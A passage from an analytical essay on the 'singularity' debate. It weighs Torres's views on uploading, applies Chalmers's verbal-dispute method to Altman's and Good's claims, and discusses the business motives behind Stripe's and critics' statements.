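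Torres argues that uploaded people would have no bodies and would not age. They could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between them would break down, leaving one vast "digital hive mind". In Torres's view, they would be a new species. But even if uploaded people could share their memories this easily, many might want to keep them private. The argument also applies much more strongly to uploading than to the phones and chatbots that Altman counted as the start of the merge. Still, if the merge ends in uploading, Altman's hope that people will survive by joining the machines depends on whether an upload is the same person, which is far from settled.

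Torres also expects rich technologists to keep everyone else from merging, as they already keep people out of their gated communities and bunkers. That behavior is a reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence for the prediction. Phones reached billions of people because companies make more money by selling to everyone, and the same incentive could spread the technology for merging.

Who would own the computers is a harder question, and it becomes more pressing if everyone is let in. An uploaded person would depend on the owner for their existence, and someone who thinks with the help of an AI model already depends on a company that can change the model overnight. Altman wrote in 2025 that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. Low prices alone would not prevent that concentration, because a single owner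 can offer a cheap service.

### Taking the word away

Kahn suggests that whether we are in the singularity "may be a matter of interpretation". David Chalmers's 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes" describes a way to check whether a disagreement is only about words. He uses William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. The man is first to the squirrel's north, then to its east, south and west, but he never gets behind it. If two people agree on these facts and still disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel, they are disagreeing only about what "go round" means.

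Chalmers's method is to ban the disputed word and have both sides restate their views without it. If they still disagree, and the new disagreement was part of the old one, the dispute was about more than a word.

Altman's 2017 case for merger and Good's case for an intelligence explosion are compatible when stated without the words "singularity", "merge" and "takeoff". Altman can still say that phones, feeds and search engines steer what people do, that people and AI systems change each other, and that machines smarter than people are coming. Good can still say that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones and leave human intelligence far behind.

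Suppose all AI research stopped tomorrow but phones and social media feeds kept spreading. Both men would expect people to become more attached to their devices, and neither would expect a machine to design its successor. Now suppose AI systems were designing their own successors on an island where nobody owned a phone. Both men would expect machine-designed successors but no growing attachment to devices. If they agree about what would happen in each case, their dispute over whether the singularity has already begun is only about what the word means.

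Good expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind, while Altman hoped that people could stay on the same team as the machines. The question is whether a person closely connected to such machines would still improve the machines' work. Experiments on human-AI teams so far favour Good's view, because people tended to make the results worse when the AI was the stronger partner.

Riemer and Peter say that asking whether people or machines are more intelligent "does not compute", because the two can't be ranked on a single scale. Much of the dispute between Altman and the Sydney critics disappears if we also drop the word "intelligence" and name particular tasks instead. Both sides accept that AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone and fails at some things any child can do.

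The remaining disagreement is about the future of the tasks involved in making better AI. Harris, summarising a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out the explosion view in steps. A system improves itself, which makes it better at improving itself, and the cycle repeats until the system is much smarter than the average person. A critic can accept the first step and deny that the others will follow. Altman says the trend towards AI-made discoveries "seems certain", while Riemer and Peter regard every improvement as part of a process that people run. If people's share of the work keeps shrinking and new generations of AI keep arriving sooner, Riemer and Peter will have been wrong about how AI improves, not just about what to call it.

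If the word "singularity" is banned, little remains of Stripe's declaration beyond the claims that people started many more companies in 2026 and that Stripe changed its plans in response. None of the critics above denies either claim.

### What the word does for the people who use it

Even a verbal dispute can have practical consequences, because words affect what people do. "Merge" suggests a partnership in which nobody loses, and Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to connect brains to computers. A "gentle" singularity sounds safe for companies to keep building. If the singularity is a future event, there is still time to set shared limits that would bind both OpenAI and its competitors.

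Some critics focus on these motives. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. The Stripe letter also had a business purpose, as it announced the company's largest acquisition ever, of the AI company OpenRouter (Stripe, 2026). Axios reports that Stripe considers private ownership the best structure for such a consequential moment. Stripe's investors may therefore have to wait longer to sell their shares on the stock market.

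But people who reject the singularity have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called talk of it "made up". His company sells the chips on which AI runs, so he gains from excitement about AI but could lose if fear of it led to regulation. Riemer and Peter, who direct a university programme for executives, conclude that we need education most of all. Anyone could find a motive for almost every position in this debate, so motives can't show which position is right.

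They are a better guide to whose evidence needs an outside check. Altman said that he came to support limits with regret, as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". That makes his support somewhat more credible, though limits may also benefit a company that is already near the lead. In Stripe's case, some outside data exist. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census Bureau figures, which found that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.
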